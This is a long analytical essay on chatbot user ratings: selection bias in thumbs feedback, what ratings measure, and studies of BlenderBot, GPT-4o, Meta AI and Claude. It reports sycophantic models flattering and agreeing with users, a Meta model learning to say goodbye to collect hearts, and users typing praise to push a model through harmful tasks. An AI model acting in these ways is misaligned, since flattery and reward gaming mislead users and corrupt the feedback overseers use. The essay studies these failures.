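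The crowdworkers found 37% of the 9,637 rated replies they judged to be bad, but this is too high an estimate for all rated replies because they judged every reply that a user called inappropriate and only one in 17 of the liked ones. Multiplying each row's total by its bad share corrects for this uneven sampling. The five rated rows then add up to about 33,900 bad replies out of 107,136, or 31.6%. The same calculation gives about 461,600 bad replies for the unrated row. In total, about 495,500 of BlenderBot's 2,745,078 replies were bad, or 18.05%.

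Users rated 6.8% of the bad replies (33,900 of 495,500) and 3.3% of the good ones, so k was about 2.1. The over-representation factor was 31.6% / 18.05%, or about 1.75. Putting k = 2.1 and p = 0.18 into the formula gives a rated share of about 32%, which matches the observed 31.6%.

Users were twice as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one, but they still left about 93% of bad replies unrated. A company that relied only on ratings to find faults would have missed those replies.

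The samples were large enough that chance error is about one percentage point either way on both the 31.6% and the 17.5%, which puts k between roughly 1.9 and 2.3. Mistakes by the crowdworkers are a bigger worry. If those mistakes had nothing to do with whether the user had clicked, they would make rated and unrated replies look more alike than they were, and the true k would be above 2.1.

Bad replies were over-represented among thumbs-down ratings but under-represented among thumbs-up ratings. Users were about 4.8 times as likely to click thumbs down on a bad reply as on a good one, but only half as likely to click thumbs up. As a result, bad replies made up 51% of the thumbs-down sample and 10% of the thumbs-up sample, compared with 18% of all replies. The overall k of 2.1 combines both effects, so it would change if users gave more thumbs up or fewer thumbs down, even if they reacted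 to bad replies in the same way.

The value of k also depends on what counts as a bad reply. In the earlier test, Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as bad if any one of the three crowdworkers disliked it. By that standard, 30% of the replies that users liked and 79% of those they disliked were bad. Under the later majority rule, the figures were 10% and 51%. The earlier test also used a smaller version of the model and different users, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

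Meta's test of BlenderBot 3x shows that a real change in quality can have little effect on users' clicks. According to crowdworkers, retraining cut bad replies from 14.7% to 5.6%, a fall of more than 60%, but users' dislikes fell by only 14%, from 1.63% of replies to 1.40%. In the launch data, users had disliked 5.8% of bad replies and 1.2% of good ones. Because good replies were far more numerous, they received nearly half of all dislikes. At those rates, dislikes should have fallen by about 22%. The difference between 14% and 22% means little, because the users' figures come from only 957 conversations and the crowdworkers judged the models on a separate set of chats.

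### How large k might be elsewhere

BlenderBot's k of about 2 does not apply to other chatbots, which have different users and faults. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by two researchers at Cisco, assumes that users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to give feedback on a bad reply as on a good one, which puts BlenderBot near the lower end. The paper presents this range as general knowledge among people who run such services, not as a measurement.

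The paper also mentions a working system in which feedback suggested that 34% of replies were good, while the true figure was 83%. For that gap, the formula gives a k of about 9.5. But the example comes from a defensive publication (a document companies publish to stop others from patenting an idea) covering the same correction method, so it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

A simulation in the paper shows how fast the error grows. The researchers took a public set of replies that GPT-4 had scored, counted 62.5% of them as good, and then imitated users who rated some replies and ignored the rest. Each topic had its own ratio between the rating rates for bad and good replies, drawn at random between 1 and a maximum. Taking the ratings at face value gave these results:

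| Highest ratio allowed in any topic | Error in the share of good replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points |
| 10 | 36 points |
| 30 | 43 points |

With a maximum of 10, only 26% of replies were good, judging by the ratings. That corresponds to a single k of about 4.7, which is less than half the maximum because most topics had ratios well below it. Even with a ratio of 1, there was a small error because some topics attracted more ratings than others. The simulation only shows what would happen if users behaved this way.

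### Why a hundred thousand ratings can be worth eight

A sample of 107,136 ratings looks large enough to settle most questions. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that explains why it isn't. The error of any sample average is the product of three quantities:

**Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ**

The first, ρ, is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having the property of interest. For BlenderBot, it measures how strongly being rated is correlated with being a bad reply. The second depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the property, or how much it varies between replies. The formula is exact and needs no assumptions about how the sample was selected, as long as the recorded values are correct.

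For BlenderBot, f is 3.9%, so the second term is 4.96. For a yes-or-no property, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.385 when p is 18.05%. The error is 31.6% − 18.05%, or 13.6 percentage points. Solving for ρ gives a correlation of 0.071, which most researchers would consider negligible.

Meng converts this into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate on average. For large populations it is very nearly f / ((1 − f) × ρ²). For BlenderBot that is 0.0406 / 0.00505, or about 8. As a check, the typical error of a random sample of eight replies is 0.385 / √8, which is also 13.6 points. The 107,136 user-selected replies were therefore about as good as eight picked at random for estimating how often BlenderBot gave bad replies, even with crowdworkers judging them.

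The usual confidence interval does not reflect this bias. Suppose crowdworkers had judged all 107,136 rated replies and found 31.6% of them bad. The standard 95% interval would run from 31.3% to 31.9%, even though the true figure was 18%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, but the rated replies were not a random sample. Meng writes that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Here, twice as many ratings with the same k would have left the estimate at 31.6% and made the interval narrower.

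Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, responses from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The effective sample size falls with the square of the correlation, and BlenderBot's correlation was 14 times as large.

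He could calculate the correlation, ρ, only because the election revealed the true result. ρ can't be calculated from a sample alone, because the sample contains no non-responders for comparison. A company with chatbot ratings has no equivalent of the election result, but it can check the rated sample against a random sample of general traffic, called a reference sample. The reference sample doesn't need to be large. Judgements on 500 random BlenderBot replies would usually have come within about 3.4 percentage points of the true rate.

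An effective sample size applies to only one question. The same 107,136 ratings could be close to a random sample for another property, such as reply length, if that property had little to do with who clicked. The effective sample size also doesn't measure how useful ratings are for finding cases to study. In the example with p at 0.1% and k at 10, it is about 13, and 13 random exchanges would almost certainly include no problematic ones, while the 10,090 rated exchanges would include 100.

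### When users rate problems less often

The rated sample can also under-represent problematic exchanges if users are less likely to rate them than unproblematic ones, in which case k is below 1.

BlenderBot's most hostile users show how this can happen. Meta's researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, which usually meant that the user was being abusive or trying to provoke the bot. About a quarter of conversations met this test. Users in these conversations rated 3.1% of replies, compared with 5.0% in the others. (These rates come from a separate tally in the BlenderBot 3x paper, which has somewhat more likes than the counts used above. With that tally, k for bad replies would be 2.0 instead of 2.1.)

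Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of BlenderBot's replies in adversarial conversations inappropriate, about four times the 0.59% in standard ones. But users marked nearly the same share as inappropriate in both, about 0.10%, so their reports didn't reveal the difference. Adversarial conversations contained about 62% of the inappropriate replies but only 30% of the reports. The most likely reason is that users who goad a chatbot into saying something offensive wanted that reply, so they see no reason to report it.

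These users still gave some honest feedback. In both adversarial and standard conversations, users were about twice as likely to leave a rating when a reply was bad as when it was good. So in the same data, ratings exaggerated how often BlenderBot gave bad replies of any kind, while users' reports obscured how much ruder it was in adversarial conversations.

A user who gets something harmful may be pleased with it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS, user messages that led to a reply the user praised were slightly more toxic than messages picked at random. Users typed this praise rather than clicking a thumbs-up. But if thumbs ratings follow the same pattern, some harmful exchanges will be over-represented among the thumbs-up and scarce among the thumbs-down, and a researcher who looks for harm only in the thumbs-down ratings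 will miss them.

Other users leave without clicking. Alexa users generally tolerated only one or two failures to understand them before ending the session, and Samsung customers who gave no rating may also have been less satisfied than those who did. Suppose users rate 2% of ordinary exchanges, but when the chatbot fails badly, nine in ten close the window at once and the rest rate the failure 10% of the time. Users then rate only 1% of the failures, half the ordinary rate, so k is 0.5, even though those who stay are five times as likely to click as usual.

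Users can also miss a problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, most of those who acted on a distorted belief that Claude had endorsed still held it at the end of the conversation. Unlike leaving, failing to notice a fault only brings k down towards 1. For k to fall below 1, something must make users click less than usual. If users stay, they might rate the faults they notice 10% of the time and treat unnoticed faults like ordinary exchanges, which they rate 2% of the time in the earlier example. Then k is 5 if they notice every fault, 2 if they notice a quarter of them, and 1.2 if they notice one in twenty.

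The direction of the bias therefore depends on the problem. Obvious nonsense will probably be over-represented in the rated sample if users are patient enough to rate it. Failures so bad that people give up will probably be under-represented, as will abuse that the user was hoping to provoke. Invented facts in confident answers may appear about as often as in general traffic, or more often if they impress people, who would then give them a thumbs-up.

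A researcher who doesn't know k, the ratio of a fault's frequency in rated exchanges to its frequency in general traffic, can badly misjudge how common the fault is. Suppose 1% of rated exchanges contain the fault. If k is 10, the fault affects 0.1% of general traffic. If k is 0.5, it affects 2%, twenty times as many exchanges.

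## What a thumb up or down expresses

A thumbs-up looks the same in the data whether the user clicked because the answer was right, because it saved an hour of work or because it was kind. Even if every user rated every reply, which would remove the selection bias, a researcher would still have to work out what each thumbs-up means.

### Four qualities and one click

A reply is correct if its claims are true, and useful if it helps with the user's task. It is agreeable if the user likes reading it, often because it supports what they already think. It may also bring a later benefit, such as a new skill or better health, which the user may never notice.

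These qualities often go together, but they can come apart. Imagine a student who finishes a proof the night before it is due and asks a chatbot whether it is right. It is wrong, because the third step divides by zero. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

| Reply | Correct | Useful tonight | Agreeable | Helps in next month's exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks great, hand it in" | No | No | Yes | No |
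| "Step 3 divides by zero, so the proof fails" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A full corrected proof, ready to copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| A reminder that every step needs a reason | Yes | No | Hardly | Hardly |

The second reply is correct but unwelcome. A tired student might give it a thumbs-down and the first reply a thumbs-up, while another student would be grateful for the warning and do the opposite. The clicks don't show which quality either student was judging.

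Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic (to agree with users and flatter them), and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

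The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On average, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less (3.73 against 4.26), although it was the hardest to talk out of a correct answer. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably.

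Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in debates that have no correct answer, so their result doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have scored lower because its tone was colder, and the experiment could not separate the effect of tone from that of disagreement. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. It sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral.

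There is less evidence on whether ratings reflect later benefit. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system helped people with gratitude writing, and participants could like the prompts it offered. Among the 110 who rated at least one prompt, those with higher like rates reported a better experience (a correlation of 0.33), but like rates had no significant association with short-term changes in well-being. People liked about 87% of the prompts they rated, so the ratings varied little and the experiment could have missed a weak association. The distinction between immediate approval and later benefit matters most in conversations with disempowerment potential, where a reply might please someone at first but cloud their judgement later.

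A rating may not reflect the user's full opinion. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewed people about a chat they had just had and asked them to score it. Many gave a perfect 5, but the scores that software generated from their interview answers were lower and more spread out. Some of the gap may come from how the software did the scoring. Still, people who give a chat top marks can often name things that were wrong with it.

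### The reply, the conversation or the product

A user who rates one reply may be judging the whole conversation. For example, someone who has planned a holiday over fifteen messages might click thumbs up under the last one, which contains only the hotel's phone number.

People can also be rating the product itself. Someone who never wanted AI summaries in their search results might give an accurate one a thumbs-down in protest. Frik and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no vote also doesn't show which aspect of an output influenced the voter.

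Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave by pressing and holding a message. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Users were probably thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the heart is recorded only on the goodbye message.

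Researchers therefore have to decide how much of a conversation a rating covers. For the Claude Thumbs data, Sharma and colleagues analysed all the turns before the rated message. This sensibly excludes anything the user had not yet seen, but it links a click on one reply to everything before it. Analysing only the rated reply would be too narrow, since it would include the phone number but miss the holiday plan.

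### Rating before the result is known

The buttons appear with the reply, often before the user can know whether the answer worked. Code may crash when the user runs it an hour later, and the user may not discover a mistake in tax advice for a year. By then the user would have to find the old conversation to correct the rating, and few people have a reason to do that.

In October 2026 researchers at Microsoft published *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment in which users' verdicts and their results moved in opposite directions. They recruited 297 people online to write two professional briefs each with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half of the participants (153 people) had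 panels prompting them to specify their reader and goal and to break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window next to an editable document. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

GPT-5.4 scored all 594 briefs without seeing their formatting. The panels had these effects:

| Outcome | People with the panels compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Quality of the first brief (scale of 1 to 4) | 0.09 higher |
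| Quality of the second brief, written without panels | 0.07 higher |
| Helpfulness of the AI, rated after the first brief (1 to 5) | 0.34 lower |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 0.25 lower |
| Mental workload during the first brief (1 to 10) | 0.75 higher |
| Time spent on the first brief | 28 minutes instead of 16 |
| Recalled the first brief's topic three days later | 65% instead of 46% |

A company that chose between the two designs by helpfulness ratings would have dropped the one that produced better briefs. Participants had used only one design when they rated it, so they could feel the extra effort but had little chance to notice that their briefs were better.

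The quality gain was small, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the AI scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.66). But people who marked a subset of 107 briefs found a larger gain of 0.44 points on the first brief, so the gain probably wasn't produced by the AI scoring. The human markers saw the original formatting, which may have influenced them. The memory result is weaker because only 159 participants returned for that test.

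The low helpfulness ratings may also have been fair. The panels took an extra eleven minutes and improved the brief by an amount many readers would hardly notice, so a busy person could reasonably call them unhelpful. If so, the ratings reflected the extra time, which the quality scores left out. The ratings came from a survey question, which avoids most of the selection problem but makes them different from thumbs ratings. A participant who saw thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the finished draft might have rated the draft and forgotten the panels.

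### Failures that draw no complaint

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count the failures that users let pass without comment. They randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, after removing immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

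They left the labelling to AI models, because checking a single conversation by hand could take extensive research. Three models first tagged each conversation with signals such as "user corrects AI" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of those tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. It found 62,557 failures:

| User's reaction in the conversation | Failures | Share |
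|---|---|---|
| No sign of complaint | 49,368 | 79% |
| Noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Reacted to some problems but missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

In some of the invisible failures, the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In others, it answered a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind. Users may even thank the chatbot after such failures, and they could also give it a thumbs-up.

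Potts and Sudhof looked for written reactions, such as a correction or a repeated request, and did not use thumbs ratings. Someone who typed nothing could still have clicked thumbs down, so the 79% is not the share of failures that thumbs ratings would miss.

The figure also depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain in writing. In longer conversations, users did not complain about 50% of failures. Nearly all of the roughly 13,000 failures with a written reaction must make up the other half, so longer conversations contributed about 26,000 failures. The remaining 36,000, more than half of the total, were in single-message conversations, where failures would almost always be counted as invisible.

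In the most common type of failure, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the user stops writing without a solution or a complaint. It is also the hardest type to verify, because people also stop writing when they have what they need. Park and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Samsung's silent customers. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a test of 10,000 conversations, but both worked from the same tags, so they could have made the same mistakes.

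To see whether the results still applied to newer models, the researchers reran 2,000 of the single-message prompts on four of them, including GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and nearly all the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw the new replies, so the test is informative about the failure rate but not about how often failures are invisible.

The differences between subjects are more useful for interpreting thumbs ratings. Complaints were most over-represented in software development, where a crash reveals the error and users often know enough to object. Confident errors that users accepted were more typical of factual questions. If clicks follow the same pattern, a low rate of thumbs-down is stronger evidence of good code than of accurate answers about history.

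### Praise in the user's next message

The best-known result on what users were asking for when a reply pleased them comes from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which Liu, Zhang and Choi presented at EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2025. The paper studies implicit feedback in the form of typed praise or criticism rather than thumbs ratings. The researchers took 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 at random from both WildChat and LMSYS. They scored each prompt for toxicity and for quality, averaging the quality score over seven criteria such as specificity and complexity.

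As well as being slightly more toxic than random prompts, those that drew praise were slightly lower in quality, according to the researchers' summary. The lower quality appears only in LMSYS:

| Average prompt quality | Random | Before praise | Before criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 0.311 | 0.181 | 0.231 |
| WildChat | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.317 |

Users' purposes probably explain much of the difference. LMSYS users came to compare models, and many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to make a model break its safety rules. WildChat users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, and some may have praised a good answer to a demanding request. These scores describe what users asked for, not the quality of the replies.

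The method for finding praise was also unreliable. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify praise in the messages and checked its results against 109 conversations they labelled by hand. Only 26% of the messages it classed as praise were praise, and it found only 32% of the actual praise. The "before praise" groups therefore probably contain many prompts that led to no praise.

The researchers also found users typing praise to encourage a model to go further with a harmful task. This can work because the praise becomes part of the conversation the model responds to. A thumbs-up adds nothing to the chat, so users have no such reason to click it. The study is a good reason to check what pleased users were asking for, but it doesn't show that prompts behind thumbs-up ratings are worse or more toxic than average.

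### What the user knows

For some requests, the user is the best judge of the reply. If a user asks for a firm but friendly email to their sister-in-law, only the user knows whether the draft would start a quarrel. An outside judge sees only the request and the reply, so they would have to guess.

Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiments show how much that guess can matter. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 1,000 LMSYS replies in light of users' criticism. A separate scoring model rated the new reply above the original 89% of the time when it was given the criticism, but only 61% when it was given just the original request. In WildChat the figures were 84% and 46%, so without the criticism the rewrites seemed slightly worse than the originals.

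For the same reason, when crowdworkers and BlenderBot's users disagreed about a reply, the crowdworkers were not necessarily right. Potts and Sudhof's AI annotators also had to infer what each user wanted before they could decide that the chatbot had missed it.

Thumbs ratings also have some connection with whether users stay. Han and colleagues checked whether new Meta AI users were still active 8 to 14 days later. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, a first-day thumbs-up ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down ratio 10 points higher with 7% lower odds. These results suggest that ratings reflect more than a passing mood, though people can also keep using a product that doesn't benefit them.

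A thumbs-down is probably more useful than a thumbs-up for finding faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the feedback signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though it also explains how the same data had probably helped make a model more sycophantic. A thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong, whereas the criticisms in Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiment did.

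### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

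OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

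Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests it compares versions by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

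OpenAI therefore used thumbs ratings in both training and testing. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways. The expert testers' impressions were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily, add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

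It is still uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and listed other possible causes, including changes to how the model used its memory of past chats. The two posts don't give the weight of the thumbs signal, compare the model with a version trained without it, or report whether the positivity rate rose during the test.

The posts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. The first presents learning from thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models, while the second describes the thumbs signal as new in the update. OpenAI may have used ratings in other ways before, for instance to find examples of false answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the April update to be the first with this additional reward. Lowe considered it risky to include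 thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The posts also don't distinguish the tastes of users in general from those of the users who leave ratings. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". That could be because most people enjoy agreement, or because people who enjoy it are more likely to leave a rating. The first would be a problem with what ratings measure and the second would be selection bias, so they would need different remedies.

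### When a company trains on the ratings

Training on ratings also changes the ratings that researchers collect afterwards. Suppose that users give thumbs up to 80% of the flattering replies they rate and 60% of the plain ones, and that both kinds are equally accurate. If 20% of rated replies are flattering, 64% of ratings are thumbs up. The company trains on these ratings, and the next model flatters in 60% of rated replies. The share of thumbs up rises to 72%, although the answers are no more accurate and users rate each kind of reply as they did before.

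Han and colleagues tested a loop of this kind on real users. They trained a model to predict which Meta AI replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three reward signals, alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot and collected at least a million prompts for each. The first version gave the heart signal no weight, the second gave it a little, and the third gave it three times as much as the second.

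| | No weight | Some weight | Most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | up 9.7% | up 28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | – | down 4% | down 16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from another model trained on the choices of expert annotators, and the researchers calculated them separately from the live test. The 28% gain is much more certain than the smaller gain in hearts. The statistical test for hearts (p = 0.034) overstates the certainty because it treats every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

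The ambiguity of target explains how the chatbot earned those extra hearts. Users had put hearts on goodbyes, so the model learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking, and both trained versions asked about half as many closing follow-up questions as the original. The tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised replies that rightly refused a request.

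A heart can only express approval, so training on both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have worked better. Han and colleagues also judged the middle version a reasonable compromise, since it earned more hearts and lost only a little helpfulness. But the experiment shows that a company can raise its users' approval by more than a quarter while its own measure of helpfulness falls. BlenderBot 3x had the opposite mismatch, in that crowdworkers saw a large improvement but users' dislikes barely fell.

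Training a chatbot on ratings can also change who rates it. If the chatbot becomes more effusive, people who dislike that may leave or stop rating, and people who want company may use it more. The next ratings then come from an audience that is more favourable to effusiveness, and training on them will push the model further in the same direction.

A rise in the share of ratings that are thumbs-up after a new release has at least three possible causes: better answers, a model that has learned what gets a thumbs-up, and a change in which users leave ratings. One way to separate the first cause from the others is to have judges compare both versions' answers to the same prompts without knowing which version wrote which. The judges should check facts and results where they can, because if they only pick the reply they prefer, they may reward the same flattery that users did.

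## Levels and trends in a year of rated Claude conversations

Between October 2024 and November 2025, the positivity rate of rated Claude conversations rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. Over the same period, a growing share of these conversations showed disempowerment potential, the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Both trends come from the Claude Thumbs data, the rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed in *Who's in Charge?*. Either trend could reflect a change in Claude, in its users or in which users choose to rate conversations.

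### Why the study used ratings

Sharma and colleagues estimated how common disempowerment potential was from a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They couldn't take a matching sample from 2024 because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. It keeps ratings much longer. The current period is five years, and an older rule set it at ten.

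The researchers therefore used 563,612 rated interactions to look back in time. They drew about 42,857 from each of 13 months and 6,475 from November 2025, which was incomplete when they stopped. (They were probably aiming for 600,000, which is 14 times 42,857.)

Because the monthly samples are the same size, estimates for the full months are about equally precise. If 5% of a month's ratings have some feature, the chance error is about 0.2 percentage points either way, or 0.5 points for the short November sample. But equal samples also hide any growth in the number of ratings. Anthropic could have received 50,000 ratings in one month and 500,000 in another, and the samples would still be the same size. A jump in volume would be an early sign that different people had started rating conversations.

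### The rise in thumbs-up

Most of the increase in positivity came in the first half of the period:

| Month | Positivity rate |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% |
| February 2025 | 79.4% |
| April 2025 | 81.7% |
| July 2025 | 83.7% |
| August 2025 | 83.5% |
| September 2025 | 81.2% |
| October 2025 | 83.7% |
| November 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

The dip in September 2025 is too large to be chance error, which is about 0.4 points for a full month. Bugs may have caused it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes some that intermittently made Claude's replies worse between August and early September. The timing matches only roughly, since positivity barely moved in August and fell when the bugs were nearly over. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, which fits the flat August figure.

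### How the classifiers worked

Sharma and colleagues distinguished three kinds of disempowerment potential and graded each one from "none" to "severe":

| Kind | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | Claude endorses questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude |
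| Action distortion | The user seeks direction on minor decisions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest and also graded four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority. Finally, it looked for signs of "actualized" disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

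To check the grades, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can matter because the study's main trend includes moderate and severe cases but not mild ones.

The same models graded every month, so a change of classifier can't explain a rise. Longer conversations could, because the grading instructions treat a pattern sustained over many messages as more serious than an isolated remark. If people began rating longer conversations, more of them would count as moderate even if Claude's individual replies were no different.

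### Rated conversations beside general traffic

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076% of general conversations, while mild reality distortion potential occurred in about 5% of rated ones. The second figure is more than 60 times the first, mostly because it counts mild cases rather than severe ones, so the ratio exaggerates the difference between the two samples.

Anthropic published general-traffic rates for each level of severity in its announcement of the study, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

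| Measure | Rated sample | General traffic, December 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the initial screen | 21.6% | 7.35% | 2.9 |
| Mild reality distortion potential | About 5% (November 2025) | About 1.7% (1 in 60) | 3 |
| Moderate vulnerability | About 4% (November 2025) | About 1.8% (1 in 55) | 2.2 |
| Actualized reality distortion | About 1% (August 2025) | 0.048% | 21 |

Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the absolute rates directly, because users chose whether to rate and may have picked unusually good or bad conversations. So the 5% is not an estimate of how often Claude distorts reality in general. Comparing the samples still shows how much they differ. The over-representation formula implies that users were about 3.1 times as likely to rate a conversation with mild reality distortion as one without it, and about 2.3 times as likely to rate one with moderate vulnerability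 as one without it.

These multiples are rough because the rated figures are approximate and the two samples come from different months. By December, an eighth of Claude.ai conversations used Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November. The rated conversations also stop at the rated message, and a conversation with several ratings may have had several chances of being selected.

The ratio of 21 for actualized reality distortion is the least reliable. It compares a peak month with a single week four months later, and the rate in the rated sample had already fallen somewhat by the autumn. The researchers also refined this classifier on only a few real examples, all from the Thumbs data.

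The rated sample may over-represent problematic interactions, as the researchers say, but the screening figures suggest, more specifically, that it over-represents conversations with emotional, moral or personal content. The screen lets through any conversation with a sign of such content, and most of these are harmless. Rated conversations were 2.9 times as likely to pass it as conversations in general traffic, and mild reality distortion was more common in them by about the same multiple. Mild reality distortion therefore made up about 23% of the conversations that passed in both samples. Moderate vulnerability made up about 19% in the rated sample and 25% in general traffic.

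If those numbers are right, users were more likely to rate personal conversations of all kinds and didn't single out the distorting ones. Longer conversations could produce the same pattern, since they give users more chances to click and more time to bring up personal matters. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the 21.6% comes from a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations. If those conversations were spread over the whole year, the figure for November alone could be different.

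Classifier errors could also distort the comparison. Suppose Opus wrongly flagged mild reality distortion in 1% of conversations in both the rated sample and general traffic. Without those errors, the rates would be 4% and 0.7%, so the real ratio would be nearly 6, not 3. The check on 50 conversations can't rule this out, because the researchers deliberately included many severe cases and drew all 50 from rated data.

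Classification questions that are accurate on one set of conversations may not be accurate on another. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations without reading them. The groups tested their questions on ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues developed their categories on Claude conversations, so the mismatch should be smaller, but those conversations were rated and may differ from unrated ones.

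### What rose, and in which conversations

All three kinds of disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample, especially after May 2025. Among the amplifying factors, vulnerability increased most. Actualized reality distortion rose from June, reached about 1% of ratings in August, and then partly declined. Actualized action distortion stayed rarer and rose gradually.

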